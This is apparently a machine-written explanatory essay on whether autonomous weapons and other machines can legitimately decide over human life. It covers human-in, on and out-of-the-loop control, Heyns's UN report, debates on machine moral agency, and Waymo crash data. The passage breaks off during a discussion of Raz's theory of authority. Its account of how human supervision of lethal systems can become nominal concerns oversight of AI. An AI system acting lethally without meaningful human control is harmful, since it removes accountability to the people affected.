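# Can intelligent robots legitimately decide over human life? Authority, human rights and legal responsibility

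## What does it mean for a machine to decide over a human life?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Such weapons are the most developed case of a wider legal and philosophical problem about whether people may give a machine the power to decide who lives or dies, or to make other decisions on which someone's life depends. The problem also arises with police robots, driverless cars, medical treatment and courts. A machine can have this power, since its output can determine what happens. The dispute is over whether it can have legitimate authority, meaning a right to decide for others that gives them reason to accept the decision.

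### Carrying out, recommending and settling

A machine can carry out a person's decision, recommend a decision to a person, or determine the outcome on its own.

A guided bomb, however sophisticated, carries out a person's decision about what to attack. Someone picks the bridge, and the electronics steer the bomb to it. For this reason, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* does not count "fire-and-forget" bombs as autonomous weapons. It also excludes loitering munitions (drones that circle until a good moment to strike) when a person has chosen the target beforehand.

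A decision-support system recommends a decision that a person then formally takes. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes two wartime examples. +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli military used a system named Lavender in Gaza to nominate tens of thousands of people as suspected members of armed groups, and that intelligence officers spent around 20 seconds on each name before a strike, often checking only that the target was male. In the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, US forces reportedly relied on Palantir's targeting platform Maven, combined with Anthropic's language model Claude, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. In both campaigns, a person formally made the decision. Whether 20 seconds of checking amounts to a decision is part of the argument over "meaningful human control", the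 standard for how much a person must understand, decide and be able to stop.

A machine decides the outcome when no person chooses the target after launch. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, among them a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reconstructs the attack from the accounts of Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. The operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station. Once close, it selected its exact target itself, most likely the propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise and strike. It hit a wall on the way in and exploded. The drone had no antennas, and its onboard computer was unencrypted, so investigators could read which kinds of object it was built to attack.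 Kramer contrasts it with earlier models, in which a remote pilot chose the target and AI handled only the "last mile" of the approach.

Even at Zaporizhzhia, people chose the city, the gas station and the sort of thing to look for. They left open which object the drone would dive at, and neither they nor the machine singled out the three people who died. "The machine decided" is therefore nearly always shorthand, and it helps to ask what was still undecided when the last person acted.

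### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and soldiers describe the person's role in relation to a "loop", the repeated cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. For example, a drone patrolling a road behind enemy lines might detect a truck with its camera, and its software might classify the truck as a military vehicle.

With a human in the loop, the drone sends the picture to an operator and attacks only if the operator approves. If the operator refuses or is asleep, or the radio link fails, there is no attack. With a human on the loop, the drone attacks unless the operator stops it in time, so a sleeping operator lets the attack go ahead. With the human out of the loop, the drone attacks without approval and nobody can veto it. The last human act was the launch, perhaps an hour earlier, when no one knew that this truck would be on this road.

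The Pentagon has its own terms for much the same scale. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" weapons and "on the loop" with its "operator-supervised" ones, and uses "autonomous" for weapons that need no operator after activation. But *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, calls systems with a human on the loop "semi-autonomous", so the term alone does not establish whether a weapon will fire if no human responds.

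Being on the loop does not guarantee much control either. Christof Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, warned that the power to override may be slight in practice, since a robot's processing can take nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no access to the information behind it. He considered such a supervisor effectively out of the loop. People do remain in what he called the "wider loop" because they program the goals, switch the system on and, if necessary, switch it off. This is delegation, which means handing over a decision while keeping the power to take it back. But being able to switch the system off does not make a person part of each particular decision. *Warfare* gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area, which still selects and engages its own targets even though the commander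 can turn it off at any time.

This wider meaning of "the loop" also explains some official reassurances. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a US defence official as saying that a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no operator to select or engage its target, so the official's statement makes sense only if "the loop" includes the decision to launch.

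The label also depends on how an army uses the machine. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can run a whole mission by itself, as having an operator on the loop. But according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts a person in the loop. The same drone could become autonomous if its owner changed that procedure.

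The line is harder to draw when a person chooses a group of targets and the weapon picks among its members. The more vaguely the person describes the group, the more the weapon decides. US policy treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm after a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is doubtful that they are still carrying out the commander's choice.

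### What "autonomy" means in a robot

In philosophy, an autonomous being governs itself, and people hold it responsible for what it does. Roboticists mean much less by the word. They call a robot autonomous to the degree that it can sense its surroundings, process that information and act without human involvement. Heyns says that the word, applied to robots, does not mean anything like free will or moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and answer for one's acts. He puts "decides" in quotation marks when he describes what a robot's processor does.

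He also distinguished autonomous machines from automatic ones. A washing machine is automatic because it works in a structured environment where its makers foresaw almost everything that could happen. An autonomous system works in an open environment, under changing conditions, and its behaviour may be unpredictable, especially when it interacts with other autonomous systems. Machine learning adds to the unpredictability. Programmers write the rules of ordinary software step by step, but a learning system derives its rules from patterns in large amounts of data, so, as Kramer notes, no one can fully predict what it might do. A machine doesn't need a mind to surprise its makers or to determine who dies.

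### Beyond the battlefield

Policing is the closest case to the military one. Heyns feared that states would use armed robots against their own populations, to put down demonstrations or fight "wars" on drugs. He also repeated an observation that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups.

Driverless cars share a lot of technology with weapons. *Warfare* points out that both must recognise objects and act on what they recognise, and that better computer vision for cars also advances military development. Unlike a weapon, which attacks on purpose, a car that kills has failed at its job, but its software may still have decided in a fraction of a second whether to brake for someone crossing the street.

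Machines have a less direct role in medicine and in court. Heyns observed in 2013 that surgical robots were already involved in matters of life and death, though they made no decision to kill. He thought that societies mostly let machines make mechanical observations, such as line calls in tennis, but not value judgements, such as those a judge makes. He added that legal systems are reluctant even to try a defendant who is absent, which suggests how much they value people meeting face to face when the stakes are high. His account is now dated, as Human Rights Watch has since investigated the effects of AI in public services, law enforcement, migration and employment. Few of these uses kill anyone directly, but they bear on whether the objection is to machines killing people or, more broadly, to machines judging them.

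### Four questions that run together

If the drone in the earlier example attacks the truck with no human in or on the loop, four things might trouble an observer. People often present an answer to one of these concerns as an answer to another.

One question is whether the drone was accurate, that is, whether its target really was a military truck. This is a question of fact, and machines may be good at answering it. Heyns granted that robots would not act from revenge, panic or fear, and that a robot facing an unknown figure could go closer and fire only if fired upon, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot at once. But he also thought that robots were poor at reading context and intentions. A machine that does well on an open battlefield might fail to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes.

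The attack could be unlawful even if the drone identified the truck perfectly, for example if it struck the truck in a crowded market where the expected harm to civilians outweighed any military gain. But an attack does not have to be perfect to be lawful. Defenders of these weapons argue that they should be judged against the conduct of the people who would otherwise decide, which, as Heyns remarked, is not always a very high standard.

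The question of legitimacy remains even if the drone was right about the truck, the attack broke no rule on targeting, and drones like it save lives on average. Heyns held that one must still ask whether it is inherently wrong to let a machine determine whom to kill and when. If it is, no level of technical competence can justify the practice. This objection goes beyond civilian casualties because it also covers the enemy soldiers in the truck, whom the law of war otherwise allows their opponents to kill.

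Finally, who answers for the attack if it was a crime or a terrible mistake? Heyns listed the programmers, the manufacturers, the commander, the subordinates who deployed the weapon and the political leaders, and found a difficulty with each of the main proposals for holding them liable. For instance, a commander is normally liable for a subordinate's crime only if he knew or should have known about it in advance, and he may not understand the robot's programming well enough to foresee what it will do. Writers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where someone ought to answer for a harm but no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

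These four questions are separate, but the answer to one can affect the answer to another. Heyns argued that if the nature of a weapon makes responsibility for its effects impossible, its use should be considered unlawful for that reason alone. Accuracy has the least bearing on the other questions. A better sensor improves compliance with the law but does not answer the objection that no machine should make the choice.

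### The two bodies of law

Two branches of international law govern killing by states. International humanitarian law, or the law of war, applies in armed conflict. It lets fighters attack enemy fighters, but they must distinguish them from civilians, must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and must take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target. International human rights law binds states in both peace and war. Its central rule on killing is the right to life, which states may not suspend even in an emergency. This right forbids arbitrary deprivation of life, meaning killing that is unlawful, unjust, unnecessary or disproportionate. Outside armed conflict, humanitarian law does not apply, and states must meet the stricter requirements of human rights law. Heyns expected robots to have particular difficulty meeting these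 requirements in police work.

### How the question reached the United Nations

Heyns was a South African lawyer and the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. His predecessor had discussed lethal robots in a 2010 report and asked for an expert group. Heyns devoted his annual report of April 2013 to lethal robots.

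He began by arguing that drones had already removed soldiers from the place where they killed, and that autonomous weapons would remove them from the decision as well. He saw this as a change in who was using the weapons, rather than another upgrade to the weapons themselves. States that risked none of their own soldiers might go to war more easily, so total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people. On the law of targeting, he concluded that robots could probably comply in some situations but not in others. After discussing the problem of responsibility, he turned to the objection he called overriding, which was that a human has to decide to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. Because machines "lack morality and mortality", he wrote, they should not have life and death powers over humans.

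His criticism of inadequate sensors was about the machines of 2013, and engineers can fix that problem, but his claim about morality and mortality would apply just as well to a far better machine.

Heyns called on every state to halt the testing, production, transfer and use of such weapons, among other activities, until there was an international framework, but did not ask for an immediate permanent ban. He also proposed a high-level panel that would report within a year. He thought the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to deploy the weapons. Later in 2013, states brought the subject into the UN's weapons talks in Geneva.

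He wrote that no one had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, but the systems he listed came close. The Phalanx gun on US warships automatically detected, tracked and fired on incoming missiles. Guard robots that Samsung Techwin built for the border between North and South Korea detected people with infrared sensors. Humans operated them, but they also had an "automatic mode". Israel's Harpy drone searched for enemy radars and destroyed them. The Harpy already looks like an autonomous weapon by his own definition, and Just Security says that it arguably was one from the early 1990s. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the usual definition covers mundane systems that have existed for decades. These older machines probably caused little alarm because of their targets. Phalanx shoots at missiles and the Harpy at radar transmitters, though people may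 be standing next to the transmitter.

By 2026 that restriction had weakened. According to Ukrainian intelligence, the V2U, a Russian drone in use since February 2025, can operate where radio control fails. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. The evidence in other cases is less clear. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes. *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), published by the German broadcaster ntv in June 2026, reported a claim that autonomous drones had attacked soldiers in a trial near Bakhmut, but the claim came from the drones' Ukrainian manufacturer. The closest equivalent to the Korean guard robots is now in Ukraine, where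 machines increasingly hold the front line, according to *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026). However, a machine can hold a trench under remote control, so its presence there does not show who picks the targets.

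## Can a machine be an agent that acts for moral reasons?

Suppose one of the ground robots on Ukraine's front line also chose its own targets, and an enemy soldier dropped his rifle, raised his hands and walked towards it. The robot's software includes a rule against firing on anyone surrendering. Its classifier labels the man as surrendering, and the robot holds fire. A decent human sentry would have done the same. Philosophers disagree about whether the robot held fire for a moral reason, or for any reason at all, in large part because they have different requirements for what counts as an agent.

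### What an agent needs

The weakest accounts of agency require only goal-directed behaviour, so the sentry robot easily qualifies as an agent. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, points out that some of these accounts count bacteria and simple trial-and-error learning programs as agents.

On a stricter view, an agent must have beliefs and aims that explain what it does. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) says that an intentional agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on the two together. In List's example, he believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes there. The robot has a similar structure, since it represents the man as surrendering, has the goals of holding the position and avoiding forbidden targets, and acts accordingly. The philosopher Daniel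 Dennett would call the robot an intentional system if we could usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. List regards successful prediction only as evidence, because he thinks an agent must actually have these states.

Responsiveness to moral reasons is more demanding. Semler divides it into noticing the morally relevant features of a situation, treating them as counting for or against an action, and changing the decision when they change. The robot fires on an attacking soldier and spares a surrendering one, so in a sense it responds to surrender. But it does so only by following a rule, without responding to the moral reasons behind it. If a technician deleted the rule, the robot would shoot the surrendering soldier, although every moral reason for sparing him would remain.

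Someone could also respond to moral reasons by following a rulebook without understanding it. Semler borrows a test of understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. People who understand why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, and reach the right conclusion about a similar case. The robot can't explain anything, and it may reach the wrong conclusion about a wounded man too weak to lift his arms.

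List sets three further conditions for an agent to be capable of being blamed. It must be able to judge its own choices as right or wrong and act on that judgement, have the information to do so, and control what it chooses. The robot has some of the information and, in a mechanical sense, the control, but it does not judge whether holding fire is right.

### Agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, define moral agency without requiring a mind. They define an agent as a system that responds to stimuli by changing its state (interactivity), can also change its state without a stimulus (autonomy), and can change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability). Whether a system has these properties depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to consider. The observer then sets a threshold on those features.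 The agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. On their account, a moral agent doesn't need free will, mental states or responsibility, so animals and organisations can be moral agents too.

The sentry robot may fail the adaptability condition if its rules are fixed, but a version that revised its rules from experience would pass. If the threshold is that it must never shoot a surrendering person, the robot respected it, whatever its reasons. A robot that spared prisoners because its designers wanted to save ammunition would also respect it. Floridi has since extended this reasoning to AI in general, which he described in 2025 as agency without intelligence.

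With this definition, an engineer or regulator can ask whether a system does harm, and whether to switch it off, without first solving the problem of consciousness. But calling something a moral agent then no longer implies that anyone could blame it, which Floridi and Sanders accept. Véliz (2021) reports in *Moral zombies* that they call an agent "accountable" if it is the source of a good or evil action, and "responsible" only if it also has the right intentional states. Véliz replies that morality is about evaluation, so anything we identify as a moral agent must already be open to praise and blame. Part of this dispute is about how to use the term "moral agent". But the definition can't settle the puzzle of whether the robot acted for a reason, because it sets reasons aside.

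### The comparison with companies

List keeps the requirement of reasons and looks for agents that meet it without a brain of their own. Companies, universities and states seem to be examples. His argument that their agency is real has two premises. The first is that we can't make sense of how some organised groups behave without ascribing aims and beliefs to them, as economists do when they model a firm as pursuing profit. The second is that if we have to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we are provisionally justified in believing that it has that property. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment don't form an agent, because treating them as one explains nothing. List also suggests that a group agent is a kind of artificial intelligence, made of people instead of electronics.

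A company can be an agent in this sense without being a moral agent. According to List, it becomes a moral agent by having procedures for judging what it may do and for acting on those judgements. Many organisations have ethics committees and compliance departments for this purpose. Outsiders can challenge such a company with moral reasons and get reasons in reply. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls such an agent "conversable". List sees no barrier in principle to a conversable machine, though he did not claim that one existed.

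The sentry robot is not conversable. An investigator might learn from a log which rule made it hold fire, but the robot cannot consider whether that rule is a good one. The army that deployed it can, because its lawyers and officers can defend the rule or change it. By List's standard, then, the army is a much better candidate for moral agency than its robot.

List discusses a weakness in the comparison between robots and companies. A company may respond to moral reasons only because the people in it do, and a robot contains no people. He answers that what matters is whether the whole entity can respond, and that different mechanisms might give it this ability. That is a fair reply to anyone who says a machine could never respond to moral reasons. But it doesn't identify a mechanism that would work in a robot, and every company we know of gets this ability from human beings.

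List also resists the idea that a machine's actions are really those of its designers. He compares designers to the parents of an adult, who shaped the person but don't normally answer for what that person does. But he also warns against concluding that a machine is responsible just because people want someone to blame. A hurricane, for example, is not responsible for the damage it causes, even when no human is responsible either.

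List describes two ways to build moral agency into a machine. Engineers can program moral constraints explicitly, as they did with the sentry robot, or they can train a system on a large set of moral decisions and let it extrapolate. Explicit constraints are easier to check in advance, but moral norms are extremely hard to write down. A trained system may capture human judgement better but is harder to verify. List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they were fit to be held responsible or if their legal representatives took on the responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

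### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two objections to autonomous weapons that were meant to hold even if the engineering improved. *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), a critical discussion of their paper, sets out one of them as follows. Programmers work by specifying instructions, so a machine could exercise moral judgement only if people could reduce moral judgement to an exhaustive list of principles. People cannot do this, so machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

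The claim that nobody can codify morality has a long history. John McDowell, following Aristotle, argued that applying any moral code mechanically would seem wrong in some cases, however carefully someone had drawn it up. For example, if the surrender rule defines surrender as dropping one's weapon and raising both hands, it excludes a man with a broken arm and includes one with a grenade up his sleeve. Adding exceptions for both would still leave out someone who surrenders by waving a shirt out of a window.

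The claim about how programmers work is much weaker. A system trained on thousands of images of surrender doesn't follow a list of written principles. *Should We Stop Killer Robots* made this point in 2015, and machine learning has since become the normal way to build such systems. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, defend a version of the objection that allows for machine learning. They argue that machines execute processes and don't "decide" anything. They also argue that no one could train a targeting system on every factor that might bear on a decision to kill, so it may correctly identify a lawful target but miss the reasons to spare that person. But no army trains its soldiers on every factor either. Soldiers extend what they have learned to new cases, and we can only find out how well a machine does this by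 testing it.

The other objection applies even if robots one day make choices as good as a soldier's. Purves and his colleagues hold that anyone who makes life-and-death decisions in war must act for the right reasons. To act for a reason, an agent must take some fact to count in favour of the act, and this requires attitudes such as beliefs or desires, which they think machines lack. On their view, even a machine that always chose correctly would be morally defective as a decision-maker. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who gives moral considerations no weight. Most people would be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruited such soldiers, even if they never killed the wrong person.

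On this view, the robot that spares the surrendering soldier does the right thing for no moral reason, since it only has a rule. But human sentries often follow the rule just because it is the rule, or because they fear a court martial. An obedient sentry can at least understand what the rule is for, and might refuse to shoot if an officer told him to ignore it. So the difference between him and the robot matters most when the rule is missing, mistaken or overridden. In an ordinary case, one could say that the people who wrote the rule had the moral reasons, and that the sentry and the robot both carried them out.

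Real soldiers also act for bad reasons. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reason is morally preferable to troops who are likely, but not certain, to act for the right one. Such a weapon would feel neither mercy nor hatred towards a prisoner. *Should We Stop Killer Robots* adds an invented example in which a soldier with sound moral judgement selects the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. It is hard to insist on using the soldier when he selects the wrong target four times as often. Purves and his colleagues conceded that a large enough improvement could outweigh their objection. If they are right, there is always a moral reason against using such a weapon, but there may sometimes be a stronger reason to use it.

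### Agents that feel nothing

Véliz argues that algorithms are not moral agents because they feel nothing. Acting for moral reasons requires valuing something, and only a being that can feel can value anything. She tests the argument on imaginary "moral zombies", which behave exactly as people do but never experience pain, pleasure, guilt or sympathy. Even they would not be moral agents, in her view, because understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing what pain is like. It doesn't require having felt every kind of pain. A person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but only because they have felt some other pain.

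One of Véliz's examples is a robot that offers to carry a person's heavy shopping. She says the person's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, because it has no desire to relieve them and no idea how they feel; it only has an instruction. Likewise, the soldier's surrender would not be a reason for a killer robot. Véliz adds that such a robot cannot reflect on the consequences of its actions and become a pacifist.

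Semler challenges the premise that valuing requires feeling. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without any sensation of wanting it. People who have never been refugees can understand why it matters morally that someone is one, and people know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though they cannot imagine its suffering. If a machine could recognise pain, knew that pain is bad for those who feel it, and gave this weight in its choices, Semler doubts that lacking feeling would disqualify it as a moral agent. Véliz would probably answer that the people in these examples have all felt something, which gives them a starting point. Semler admits that the claim is partly speculative, because nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness, but thinks that the other side must now explain what feeling adds.

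Neither philosopher would call the sentry robot a moral agent. They would disagree about a future robot that could explain why it is wrong to kill a surrendering man, recognise unusual ways of surrendering, and refuse an order to fire. Semler seems to have the stronger argument about what such a machine could know. It is less clear whether anything could matter to it, since a desire defined purely by its effects on behaviour may not be what Véliz means by caring.

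Véliz also worries that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, those who design and deploy them will escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful about calling algorithms moral agents, but it doesn't show whether they are. Nor would calling them moral agents need to excuse the people behind them, since two agents can both be to blame for the same act.

### The moral answers of language models

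Véliz wrote in 2021 that you can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. Large language models have made this less obvious, since a user can type in an argument and get a different answer. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated ethical advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the advice in The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. But the raters were judging texts, and a text can contain excellent reasons that played no part in producing its answer.

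Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder examined the consistency of such answers in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). They gave several models 22 dilemmas and compared their answers with those of 285 Americans. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models' answers were more altruistic than the people's. When a dilemma set costs and benefits against a moral rule, the models' answers favoured inaction more strongly. A follow-up with 474 participants found that most of the models, unlike the humans, were biased towards answering "no". A model might therefore advise against an act when asked whether to do it, but in favour of it when asked whether to refrain. Another experiment, with 491 participants, found the same biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

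Rewording a question does not change the moral reasons, so a model whose answer changes with the wording is not responding to those reasons. This is evidence that those models are not reasons-responsive, at least on those dilemmas. It is weak evidence about newer models, which may be more consistent, and humans are also inconsistent but are still agents. List and Semler care about what a system can do with reasons, so they would count consistent answers in a machine's favour, although advising on a dilemma is different from acting well in one. Consistent answers would not persuade Véliz, because a moral zombie could also give them.

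### Authority and blame

Legitimate authority might not require moral agency. People have good reason to leave a building when the smoke alarm goes off, although the alarm understands nothing about fire. If the sentry robot recognised surrender far more reliably than any human, its commander would have a reason to let its classification determine whether to fire. That reason depends only on the robot's competence, and it may not be enough to give the robot a right to decide, particularly from the point of view of the person surrendering.

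A robot needs more than competence to be blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that people are morally responsible when their voluntary actions have morally significant outcomes that make praise or blame appropriate. Suppose the robot misreads one surrender in 10,000 and kills the man. Its excellent record doesn't make it a suitable target for blame, because we blame killers on the assumption that they could have seen why the act was wrong and acted on that. Punishment would be equally empty. As Véliz says, locking up a robot would only be a show, since losing freedom is a punishment only for a being that values it.

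The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* recommends building military robots to interpret human expressions of blame and respond appropriately, because they will sometimes make mistakes. This could improve the robots, but it turns blame into a form of retraining, and the family of someone killed by a robot may want someone who can answer for the death. If the robot can't, a person or an institution must, or there will be a responsibility gap. A legislature might make the robot a legal person so that it could owe compensation, but this would not make it a moral agent.

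Moral agency would not be enough to give a machine authority either. Semler notes that if a machine without consciousness could be a moral agent, opponents of robot judges would need some other reason to keep it from passing sentence. They could easily find one, because we already refuse that power to almost all moral agents, including the people watching a trial from the public gallery.

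## Does deciding better than people give a machine the right to decide?

The main argument for letting machines make life-and-death decisions is that they may make fewer fatal mistakes than people do. If so, more people will die if humans stay in charge, and anyone who insists on human control has to justify those additional deaths. The argument requires only that the machine get better results, not that it have a mind or act for moral reasons.

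### Robots and soldiers

In 2010, the roboticist Ronald Arkin applied this argument to weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He was convinced that robots could behave better than soldiers in battle, though he did not expect them to behave perfectly. Much of his evidence was about soldiers' misconduct. In a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines serving in Iraq, about 10% reported mistreating non-combatants, for example by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Asked whether they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant, 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not say that they would.

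Arkin expected robots to have advantages such as freedom from fear and the ability to hold fire when in doubt, and Heyns later agreed that they had these advantages. Robots might also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. This tendency may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot that accompanied soldiers could also report their crimes, which might deter soldiers from committing them. Heyns added that robots do not rape, and that they would not torture civilians unless someone had programmed them to.

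Three years later Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, suggested that there might be a "moral imperative" to use robots that followed the law of war better than soldiers. He compared this with Human Rights Watch's view that armies fighting in cities have a moral duty to use precision-guided bombs. He thought the organisation contradicted itself by calling for a ban on autonomous weapons before research had shown whether they could protect civilians better. Heyns reported a legal version of the argument, that states could be obliged to use robots if they were able to program them to comply with humanitarian law better than the human alternatives. The duty to take feasible precautions against civilian harm would be an obvious basis for this obligation.

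Both versions are conditional. Arkin's laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation, and he listed distinguishing fighters from civilians among the unsolved problems. He wanted to confine such robots to narrow situations in wars between states, and he supported Heyns's call for a moratorium. His evidence that soldiers often behave badly doesn't establish that robots would behave well. Some of the motives he lists for killing civilians, such as punishing a population or ethnic cleansing, are policies that leaders choose. A robot army could carry out those policies without sharing the motives, which Arkin calls alien to artificial intelligence.

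Even so, the argument has force. Robert Sparrow, a critic of these weapons, concedes in *Robots and Respect* that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have usually admitted, though he still finds something ethically problematic about it.

An error rate doesn't count the lawful killings that a soldier might have declined to carry out. Heyns pointed out that soldiers sometimes show grace and compassion beyond what the law requires, whereas a robot built to meet the legal minimum cannot exceed it. Arkin himself cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15% of the American soldiers he interviewed in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the opportunity. Historians have since disputed this claim, but if anything like it is true, replacing soldiers with robots could remove a lot of restraint without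 raising the error rate.

### Evidence from driverless cars

Driving provides much better evidence that a machine can outperform people at a dangerous task. By the end of June 2026, the American company Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had 0.67 crashes involving an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, or about three where human drivers would have had about 58.

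The comparison has limits, most of which Waymo acknowledges. It covers streets in five urban areas with little snow and leaves out freeways. The human figure includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison doesn't show how a Waymo car compares with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo also raises the human figure because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough for the company to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

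An independent study reached a similar result with less data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. For all crashes a person would normally report to the police, the reduction was 68%. It was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. The institute could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

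This evidence gives regulators a strong reason to allow Waymo's cars, even though they still crash. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation modelling study, which found that introducing driverless cars when they are slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting years until they are much safer. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human*, the association's head, Jonathan Adkins, complained that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

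But driving is an easier case than war. Almost everyone on the road wants to avoid a crash, and people largely agree on what counts as one. In war, an enemy will try to fool a weapon's sensors, and armies rarely publish how many attacks they make, let alone how many go wrong.

### Fewer errors, more deaths

A machine can make fewer errors per decision than people and still cause more wrongful deaths. In an invented example, an army's human operators make 1,000 decisions a year about whether to attack, and these lead to 10 wrongful deaths. The army replaces the operators with a machine that causes only 4 wrongful deaths per 1,000 decisions. Because each decision now takes little effort, the army makes 3,000 a year, which lead to 12 wrongful deaths.

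| | Decisions | Wrongful deaths per 1,000 decisions | Total wrongful deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Machine | 3,000 | 4 | 12 |

The number of wrongful deaths rises by 20% even though the error rate falls by 60%. The human error rate is 2.5 times the machine's (10 ÷ 4), so if the army makes more than 2.5 times as many decisions as before, more people die by mistake.

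The same calculation is reassuring for driverless cars. Dividing 3.77 by 0.67 gives about 5.6, so if Waymo's cars replaced all human driving at these rates, total mileage would have to grow to 5.6 times its present level before injury crashes increased. Waymo puts the threshold at an 80% rise in total mileage, which makes its case look weaker than it is. People are unlikely to travel 5.6 times as far just because a computer is driving. It is much harder to predict how many targets an army would attack if finding them took almost no effort. The number could grow very quickly, judging by the Lavender system, which reportedly nominated tens of thousands of people in Gaza as targets.

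Heyns also argued that if the public would not support sending troops, the real alternative to an attack by unmanned weapons may be no attack. The machine's 4 errors per 1,000 should then be compared with zero. He considered the objection that this reasoning would also condemn smart bombs and anything else that makes war less bloody. He answered that reducing the risks of war is different from removing them for one side only, which turns war into one-sided killing. That answer is mainly about fairness. A simpler answer is that people can make this comparison without ruling out any technology, as long as they count the decisions as well as the errors.

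Making more decisions can also save lives. If hospital software assesses three times as many patients as the doctors could, the 12 deaths from its mistakes have to be weighed against the deaths of patients whom nobody would otherwise have seen in time.

### Raz's conditions for authority

Even if a machine decides better than people once the extra decisions are counted, it doesn't follow that anyone has a duty to accept what it decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, as a doctor's diagnosis does, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act, as a speed limit does. A machine's accuracy is clearly relevant to whether people should believe it, but it takes a further argument to show that they should obey it.

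The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered an account of legitimate authority that makes a lot depend on performance. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how anyone could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the "service conception", is that an authority is legitimate when it helps the people under it to do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017) sets out its conditions in *The Service Conception*, and an invented hospital case can illustrate them. An intensive care unit has one free bed and two patients who need it. Software estimates how much the bed would improve each patient's chance of survival and assigns it to the one who would gain more. The other patient, Maria, has to wait.

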